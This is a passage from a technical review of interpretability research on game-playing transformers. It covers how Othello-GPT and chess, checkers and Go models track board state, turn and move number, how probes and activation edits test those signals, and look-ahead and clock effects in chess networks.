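where s_t is the board after t moves and x_t is the latest move. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, explain why a transformer cannot do this for long. A layer that computes s_t needs s_{t−1} as input, so s_{t−1} must come from a lower layer. Each update therefore takes place at least one layer higher than the last. Eight layers allow about eight such updates, while a full game needs up to 60.

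A reader commenting on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* pointed out that if the model finishes computing the board in its sixth layer, it cannot use the finished board for move 29 to work out the board for move 30, because it finishes both in that layer. It has to rely on partly computed information about earlier moves instead.

Some problems allow a shortcut because their updates can be combined in any grouping. One layer can merge neighbouring moves into pairs, the next can merge pairs into fours, and so on. Sixty moves would need about six such layers, since log₂ 60 ≈ 5.9. Mozer and colleagues cite proofs that depth of this order is enough for certain state-tracking problems, but note that these do not show that training will find such a solution. It is also unclear whether Othello allows this shortcut. The discs that a move flips depend on the rest of the line at that moment,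 so there is no obvious short summary of what two moves do to every possible board.

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) found in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* that language models learned a shortcut of this kind when they tracked the order of objects through a series of swaps. Some models first used the parity of the reordering to rule out many answers and then refined the result. If every step is a single swap, this parity is whether the number of steps is odd or even. Turn parity could play a similar role in Othello-GPT, as an easily computed first signal that later layers build on, but this is only an analogy.

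### Flipped discs and gradual correction

Nanda and colleagues also trained a linear probe to identify the discs that the latest move flipped. As the table shows, this probe improves along with the board probe. This makes sense because the model needs to know who owns the discs to work out which ones flip, and it needs the earlier flips to know who owns them.

To test whether the model uses this information, they chose a flipped disc at random and subtracted its "flipped" direction from the activations. They then compared the predictions with the legal moves on a board where that disc had not flipped. The edit reduced the average number of errors by 71%, from 1.686 to 0.486, while their edits to a disc's owner reduced it by 96%. The model probably uses the flipped signal, but the edit may also have changed the disc's owner directly. Newly flipped discs are always "theirs", so the "flipped"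 and "theirs" directions are likely to overlap. For one analysis, *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* had to make the "flipped" direction perpendicular to the "theirs" direction.

That study also proposes that the parity-selective heads correct the board as they copy it, because they give more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the disc in question. In one example, black flipped D3 at position 16, but the first layer still represented it as white at position 18. At position 19, the second layer's attention step changed D3 to black, its color before white's latest move, and the feed-forward step then recorded that this move had flipped it back to white.

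A simplified version of this mechanism, using only the board, the flipped signal and an average activation, matched the real attention output on 81.8% of disc owners over 64,000 games. The flipped signal alone matched it on 76.8%. Guessing would match about 50%, so the mechanism captures much of what attention does, but far from all of it.

Discs that rarely flip should need less correction. *How GPT learns layer by layer* found that first-layer features for disc ownership were concentrated on corners and edges, while those in the second and fourth layers also covered the centre. The paper interprets the early features as capturing the shape of the board. Another possible reason is that a corner disc never changes owner, so the model can tell who owns it from who placed it.

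By the sixth layer, the model clearly represents the result of a flip. Cao and colleagues took 1,000 moves that flipped a single disc and compared each with another legal move from the same position that didn't flip that disc. The probe's score for "mine" minus its score for "theirs" differed by an average of 13.98 between the two moves. Both moves came from the same player at the same point in the game, so neither the turn nor the move number can explain the difference.

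### Legal moves before the board

If the model always computed legal moves from a complete board, it should represent the board correctly before it identifies the legal moves. To check this, Nanda and colleagues found the earliest layer at which their probe classified all 64 squares correctly, and the earliest at which the model's N highest-scoring squares were exactly the N legal moves. Until about move 30, the legal moves were not correct at an earlier layer than the board. After that they sometimes were, and this became more common as the game went on.

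The original comparison is stricter for the board than for the moves. A single wrong disc in a far corner delays the "correct board", even if no legal move depends on it. Nanda and colleagues therefore tried two looser criteria:

- **Most of the board:** at least 90% of the squares, or 58 of the 64, must be right.
- **The minimum set:** only the squares that make each legal move playable must be right. For a capture, these are the empty square, the opponent's discs in the line and the player's own disc at the end.

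Under both criteria, the model still computed the legal moves before the board in some late positions. The minimum-set result is more informative because its criterion excludes irrelevant discs. It even excludes some relevant ones, since the discs that make one move legal do not show that the other empty squares are illegal. However, it could require more discs than necessary when a move captures in several directions, since a capture in any one direction makes the move legal.

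The "earliest layer" measure has another weakness because it can count a lucky guess, even if the next layer gets the moves wrong. With four empty squares, two of them legal, choosing two at random gives the right set one time in six. With 20 empty squares and ten legal moves, the chance is 1 in 184,756. Luck could therefore contribute in the last few moves of a game, but it cannot explain a change that starts around move 30.

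The method is also biased in the other direction. Each layer has its own trained board probe, but the output matrix is suited to the last layer, so the legal moves may be available even earlier than the comparison suggests.

The board probe also becomes less accurate late in the game, and there are more positions where it doesn't get the whole board right at any layer. This alone could explain the result, because the model will tend to compute a harder board in a later layer, even if it computes the legal moves no earlier. Nanda and colleagues leave open whether the model computes the board less accurately because it has another way to predict moves, or learned another way because it couldn't compute the board accurately.

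The model still uses the board late in the game, though. In 1,000 positions after move 30, editing the board reduced the average number of errors from 1.988 to 0.112, a 94% reduction, almost the same as over the whole game. But in some of these positions, the model computed the board before the legal moves. Scoring the others separately would show whether the model still uses the board when it gets the legal moves right first.

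### What could explain the change

Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model may have separate circuits for the endgame. Such a circuit might combine "this square is empty" with "the player's own discs surround it" or "it is on the edge", without needing the whole board. They also suggest that early layers make simple guesses, which later layers refine using the board. If so, the model could use the same simple rules throughout the game, with the rules being right more often near the end.

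The task also changes as the board fills up. Fewer squares remain and each is more likely to be legal, so simple rules should do better. This fits well with gradual refinement and requires no special endgame circuit. Refinement is probably the better default explanation, because the predictions improve steadily through the layers and board edits still work late in the game. Endgame circuits could still operate alongside it.

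*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports that Mamba models, a recurrent alternative to transformers, often failed to recover the full Othello board but recovered enough of it to give the right legal moves. Training that rewards only legal predictions may do little to make a model get the remaining discs right.

Comparing positions at the same move number could help separate the effect of difficulty from that of time. After 45 moves, 15 squares are always empty, but nearly all of them may be legal moves in one game and only a few in another. If the model computes the legal moves before the board mainly in positions where nearly all the empty squares are legal, then the difficulty of the prediction matters, because the move number is the same.

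Clock neurons could also contribute, for instance by strengthening endgame rules. But the timing of the change is not evidence that they do, because the number of empty squares, the share of those squares that are legal moves and the accuracy of the board probe all change as the game goes on.

A direct test would take late-game positions in which the legal moves become correct at an earlier layer than the board, set the clock neurons in the early layers to their average values at move 20, and measure again at which layer each becomes correct. If clock neurons cause the change, the legal moves should become correct at a later layer, while the layer for the board stays about the same. Changing other neurons by a similar amount should not have this effect. The final predictions alone might not show the effect, because later layers may correct the early guesses.

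### Errors over the course of the game

The 6×6 model's top prediction was always legal for the first 11 moves and for the last one. The error rate peaked at 1.4% on move 27 of 32. Errors probably increase because the board representation becomes less accurate as the game goes on, and disappear on the last move because only one square is empty, so the model can predict the move without tracking who owns the discs.

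The exact peak error rate is uncertain. A 1.4% error rate at move 27 would by itself give an average of about 0.045% over the model's 31 predictions, higher than the 0.03% reported for all positions. The two figures may come from different samples, and the one for move 27 may be based on few games.

For the full-size model, Cao and colleagues report that the probability of an illegal move reaches 7.1% by position 58. According to their appendix, this is the cumulative probability of an illegal move at any point so far, although the main text presents it as a next-move probability. A cumulative probability would tend to rise even if the risk per move stayed constant. When the model generated 1,000 games by sampling from its own predictions, 115 contained an illegal move. That averages about 0.2% per move, which does not show whether late moves are riskier.

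### Signals that span successive moves

Most probes read the activations at one position. Cao and colleagues also looked at how far the activations move from one position to the next. Their measure is the step length

d_t = ‖z_t − z_{t−1}‖

where z_t is the residual vector after the sixth layer at move t. They compared each step with the average at the same move number in legal games, so that ordinary differences between early and late moves would not look like violations. Their detector then compared the four steps starting at a suspect move with the four before it. It treated shorter-than-usual steps as a sign of an illegal move.

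The detector was tested on 500 games, each with one move between moves 10 and 34 replaced and the rest of the list unchanged. Its AUROC was about 0.68, where chance is 0.5. It did better on moves to empty squares that captured nothing for the player (0.76) than on moves to occupied squares (0.60). Measuring steps between sparse-autoencoder features instead of raw activations raised the overall AUROC to about 0.75 with the best autoencoder.

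The signal is real but weak. With the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, the detector caught 66% of illegal moves but also flagged 32% of legal ones. The detector also uses four later steps, three of which come after the suspect move, when the remaining moves may no longer fit the board. Some of the signal may therefore reflect that mismatch, and the model could not use the full measure when predicting the next move. Cao and colleagues do not claim that step length affects the predictions.

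The own/opponent encoding does not readily explain why illegal moves produce shorter steps. After each move, only flipped discs keep their label, so a move that captures nothing switches the label of every disc already on the board. That should make the step longer if each label change contributes equally. The step may be shorter because the model has no newly flipped discs to record.

The extra effect of an illegal move seems to fade. Cao and colleagues compared the effect of an illegal move with that of a different legal move, letting the model continue the games itself. More than eight moves later, both had shifted the activations away from the original game by the same amount, to within 0.5%.

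Step length could also help test how the model handles forced passes. The move list doesn't mark passes, so a move out of turn looks the same as a move after a forced pass, except that in a forced pass the other player had no legal move. If the model tracks the true turn, the step should be shorter than usual only when the other player could have moved. If it relies on parity alone, the step should also be shorter after a forced pass.

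## Repeating the tests on chess, checkers and Go models

Othello-GPT receives only a list of squares, so a signal for time must come from a token's place in the list or from the moves themselves. Some other game models read text with printed move numbers, and others read a description of the position that states who moves next. A turn probe could score 100% on all of these models, even though some have to infer whose turn it is and others can copy it from the input.

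A common chess opening illustrates this. Each player advances the king's pawn two squares and then brings out a knight: e4, e5, Nf3, Nc6 in chess notation. Counting each player's turn as one move, as in Othello, n = 4 and white is to move. A model can receive this position in four formats:

| Format | The position as input | Side to move | Move number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare move list | e2 e4 e7 e5 g1 f3 b8 c6 | Follows from place in the list | Follows from place in the list |
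| Game text | 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3. | Follows from punctuation | Printed |
| Position description | r1bqkbnr/pppp1ppp/2n5/4p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKB1R w KQkq - 2 3 | Stated (w) | Stated (3) |
| Board from the mover's side | The mover's and the opponent's pieces on each square | Removed | Absent, except for hints from recent positions |

Chess has no passes. A player without a legal move has either lost or drawn, so the turns always alternate.

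### Bare lists of chess moves

Davis and Sukthankar, in *Decoding Chess Mastery*, examined the attention heads of a 12-layer model from *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021). The model takes each move as two tokens, the starting square and the ending square, so the turn changes every two tokens. If i is a token's place in the list, counted from zero, the sign

(−1)^⌊i/2⌋

is +1 for white's tokens and −1 for black's, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The parity of i only separates starting squares from ending squares.

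Davis and Sukthankar averaged each head's attention over 1,000 games. In 20 of the 144 heads they found a pattern they call "Big Checkers", in which the head attends to the earlier moves of one player. These heads resemble the parity-selective heads in Othello-GPT, but distance alone cannot produce the pattern, because the token before an ending square belongs to the same move and the token before a starting square belongs to the opponent's. The heads probably need a position signal that repeats every four tokens. The averages cover only the first ten moves of each game, and they did not remove the heads to test whether the model's predictions depended on them.

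Pawn promotions offer a test similar to a forced pass in Othello. A promotion adds a third token for the new piece, which shifts every later token by one place. The sign above then gives the wrong player for every ending square until the next promotion. Unlike an unmarked pass, a promotion leaves a visible token, so a model could correct for it more easily. Davis and Sukthankar cut each game to 20 tokens partly to avoid promotions, so we cannot tell from their averages whether the heads adjust.

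*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a model trained to imitate human players. Allie represents each possible move with a single token, so a turn probe on it could never beat a parity baseline.

### Game text with printed move numbers

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained models with 8 and 16 layers to predict chess game text one character at a time. Moves vary in length, so a character's position in the text gives only a rough move number. But the exact number appears before each of white's moves, and the model learns to predict it, which it can do by adding one to the previous move number. A probe for the move number could therefore succeed by reading a copy of the number in the text.

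Karvonen trained one set of 64 board probes on white's moves and another on black's, but did not specify the exact character at which the probes read the activations. The best probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% in untrained networks. Each set covers only one side's moves, so the result fits an own/opponent encoding and a colour encoding equally well. Applying the white-move probes to black's moves, with the labels swapped, would help distinguish the two encodings, as it did in Nanda's Othello experiment.

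*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) uses fixed colour labels instead and reads activations only at the last token of each move. If its probes pool both players' moves, high accuracy would suggest the model represents colour itself, because a linear probe cannot easily recover colour from ownership.

Joshi, Sharma and Modi (2024), in *CheckersGPT*, trained similar models on checkers games written as "1. 10-15 22-18 2. 15x22 25x18". They probed the activations at the full stop before one player's move and at the space before the other's. The character alone shows whose turn it is, so a turn probe at these characters should score 100% even at the input of an untrained network.

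In checkers, the players' moves alternate even when a move captures several pieces. The notation records a double jump as a single move, such as 7x14x21, and a player with no legal move loses instead of passing. If a dataset listed the jumps separately, as 7x14 and 14x21, the same player would have two entries in a row, as after a forced pass in Othello.

The board probes in CheckersGPT were much less accurate than Karvonen's, reaching at most 87.2%, compared with about 76% for probes in an untrained network of the same size.

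A researcher could test whether a model copies the printed move number or counts the moves by changing "3." to "13." without changing the moves. A probe's predicted move count should rise by about ten if the probe reads a copy of the printed number, but should hardly change if it relies on the moves or the board. Some errors might occur because the altered text is unlike the training data.

### Descriptions that state the turn

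Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained models on single chess positions, mainly to predict how the chess engine Stockfish would rate each legal move. The input is a standard position description encoded as 77 tokens. *Learning to Plan via Supervised Contrastive Learning and Strategic Interpolation* (2025) uses the same format. For example, "w KQkq - 2 3" means that white is to move, that both players can still castle on either side, and that no *en passant* capture is available. The 2 is the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move, and the 3 means that the third pair of moves is next.

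A probe for the side to move or the move number would prove nothing here, since both are in the input. What matters is whether the model uses them, and the rules of chess predict what should happen when a researcher edits each field:

- **Side to move:** changing "w" to "b" should make the model rate the position from black's point of view.
- **Moves since the last capture or pawn move:** raising this from 2 to 98 should bring many slow wins closer to a draw, because a player can claim a draw when the count reaches 100.
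- **Move number:** changing this should have no effect, because the rules do not depend on it.

The last edit could reveal a signal that a probe can read perfectly but the model does not use. If the output does change, the model has probably learned that some positions are more typical of certain stages of the game.

The description includes the number of moves but not the moves themselves. Ruoss and colleagues point out that their models therefore cannot detect a draw by threefold repetition, which depends on whether the same position has occurred before. They handle this with a separate check outside the model.

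### Boards seen from the mover's side

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source chess engine whose recent networks are transformers. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes an input of 64 tokens, one for each square, with the board flipped to the perspective of the player about to move. The mirror image of the example position, with the colours reversed and black to move, would therefore give the network the same input for the current board.

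A probe could still sometimes predict the colour. For example, after white's first move, the opponent has moved a piece and the mover has not, so black must be to move. Success would be more informative here than in the other formats, because the probe would have to rely on something inferred from the board. But the best move does not depend on the colour, so inferring it would do little to help the network choose a move.

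A researcher would first need to check that the input doesn't directly include the colour. Each square's token contains 112 numbers: 96 for the pieces in the current and seven previous positions, eight for repetition flags, and one for a counter of moves without progress. That leaves seven for castling and *en passant*, which probably need fewer, so the raw input could contain a colour flag that the description omits.

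The listed inputs don't include the move number, but a model could infer it from the previous positions early in the game. In the example, only four earlier positions exist, so three of the seven places for them must be empty or filled artificially.

Some chess networks also predict how long the game will last. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) lists game length among the outputs of a Leela transformer, and the convolutional network in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) learns to predict the remaining length. These predictions may help a probe estimate the move number, because there are usually few moves left late in the game. But the remaining length depends mainly on the position, not on how many moves the players took to reach it.

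One head in the last layer of Monroe and Chalmers' largest model gives roughly equal attention to all the opponent's pieces. They suggest that it may help identify whether the game is in the opening, middlegame or endgame, but it may instead help compare the two sides' material. No published study appears to have probed any of these chess or checkers transformers for side to move, move number or game phase.

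### The same board at different times

In Othello, the number of discs fixes the move number. In chess, players can reach the same board in different numbers of moves, for example by advancing a pawn in two steps instead of one:

| Game | n | Side to move | End of the position description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 | 4 | White | w KQkq - 2 3 |
| 1.e3 e6 2.e4 e5 3.Nf3 Nc6 | 6 | White | w KQkq - 2 4 |
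| 1.e3 e5 2.e4 Nc6 3.Nf3 | 5 | Black | b KQkq - 2 3 |

All three games end with the same pieces on the same squares. The games with n = 4 and n = 6 also have the same side to move and the same last two moves. In a bare-list model, a researcher can compare a move-number probe's estimates for them:

slope = (estimate at n = 6 − estimate at n = 4) / 2

The slope is near 1 if the probe follows the number of moves in the list and near 0 if it follows the board. The same comparison on single neurons would help separate clock neurons from neurons that respond to the stage of the game. Both inputs are legal games, so the test avoids the mismatched position vectors that a similar test in Othello requires.

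The test needs many pairs because the difference in move number is small. If a probe's errors are independent and have a standard deviation of three moves, the slope from one pair has a standard deviation of about 2.1. Averaging over 1,000 pairs reduces this to about 0.07.

The games with n = 4 and n = 5 reach the same board but differ in the side to move. A neuron that responds to the colours of the pieces should give similar activations in both games, while one that responds to the turn or to ownership should not. The last move also differs, so the researcher should average over pairs with many different last moves. Endgames provide more such pairs, because one king can return to its square in three moves while the opposing king returns in two.

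Differences in apparent skill could also affect the comparison. Karvonen's models estimate how skilled the players are, and a skill probe classified 99.4% of games that began with 20 random moves as low-skill. Taking two moves to advance a pawn two squares might look like weak play, which could change the predictions for reasons unrelated to time. Comparing the longer game with others of the same length and similar quality would help control for this.

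If a Leela network receives only the current board, its inputs at n = 4 and n = 6 are identical, so its activations are also identical and no probe can distinguish the games. A move-number probe on such a network can only estimate the typical move number for similar boards.

In checkers, the test is possible only in some positions. Until someone makes a capture or gets a king, every move advances one piece by one row, so adding up the rows the pieces have advanced gives the move number. After that, the sum no longer reliably matches the move number.

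In Go, the board does not fix the move number because players can capture stones and pass:

n = stones on the board + captured stones + passes

Two Go games that both start with no stones can reach the same board at different move numbers if one had more captures. Colour also affects the result in Go, because white usually receives extra points for moving second, so a network that receives the board from the mover's side may still need information about which colour is moving.

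None of the studies discussed here looks for time signals inside a Go model. *The Chess Transformer* (2020), which trained GPT-2 on chess games, mentions an earlier Go transformer by the same researchers. A model of that kind would be a natural candidate for the test.

### Information about future moves

In some chess research, "time" means moves that have not yet happened. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines whether Leela represents its own later moves when choosing the next one. The researchers used puzzles that Leela solved but a weaker network did not. Each puzzle's best line had at least three moves, starting with the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move.

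Jenner and colleagues replaced the activations on one square at a time with activations from a slightly altered position. In layer 10, replacing those on the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50% to about 13%. The largest effect among the 61 squares outside the comparison averaged 0.55. A probe also identified the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

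"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" describes one attention head as moving information "backward in time", from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. Setting the head's attention weight between these two squares to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. "Backward" refers to the order of moves in the best line. The head passes information between squares during a single run of the network and need not encode how many moves the players have already made.

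This is good evidence of look-ahead in difficult tactical positions, but the puzzles are not typical of chess. In 83% of them, the first two moves land on the same square, often because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) also found look-ahead in a Leela network, but instead of probes it used features learned without labels.

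The same-board test can distinguish look-ahead from a signal for elapsed moves. If two games reach the same position with the same side to move, one at move 20 and the other at move 60, the best continuation should normally be the same unless a draw rule matters. A look-ahead probe should give the same output for both games, while a probe that tracks the number of moves should give different outputs.

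### Thinking time and the players' clocks

Allie also predicts how many seconds a human would spend on the next move. A linear layer computes this prediction from the model's final activations, and training minimises the squared difference between the prediction and the time the player took. The layer has the same form as a linear probe, but it is trained with the rest of the model, so training shapes the activations to make thinking time readable by the layer. Its accuracy therefore would not show that a transformer trained only to predict moves develops such a signal. Fitting a probe to a model trained without this output would test that.

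Allie explores more continuations when it predicts that a human would think for longer. Its input includes the players' ratings and the game's time limits. Dziwniel and Lu (2026) point out in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* that the input doesn't include how much time the players have left.

Dziwniel and Lu trained two otherwise very similar transformers, one with access to the players' clocks and recent thinking times and one without. When players had less than 5% of their starting time left, they took an average of 1.2 seconds per move. The model with this information predicted 1.3 seconds, and the one without it predicted 3.1 seconds.

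Dziwniel and Lu also tested the effect of the clock while keeping the board the same. In positions where players were critically short of time, humans blundered on 11.6% of moves and the model, given the real clock times, on 11.4%. When they replaced the time inputs with those of a player who had plenty of time, the model's blunder rate fell to 9.0%. The experiment shows that the model uses these inputs, but not where it represents them internally.

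The model without a clock still predicted shorter thinking times when players were running out of time, with an average of 3.1 seconds compared with 5.2 when they had more than half their time left. So the positions must contain some clues, perhaps about the stage of the game or how fast the players are moving. A probe for remaining time in Allie would need a baseline that uses the move number and the time limits, because the input already provides both.
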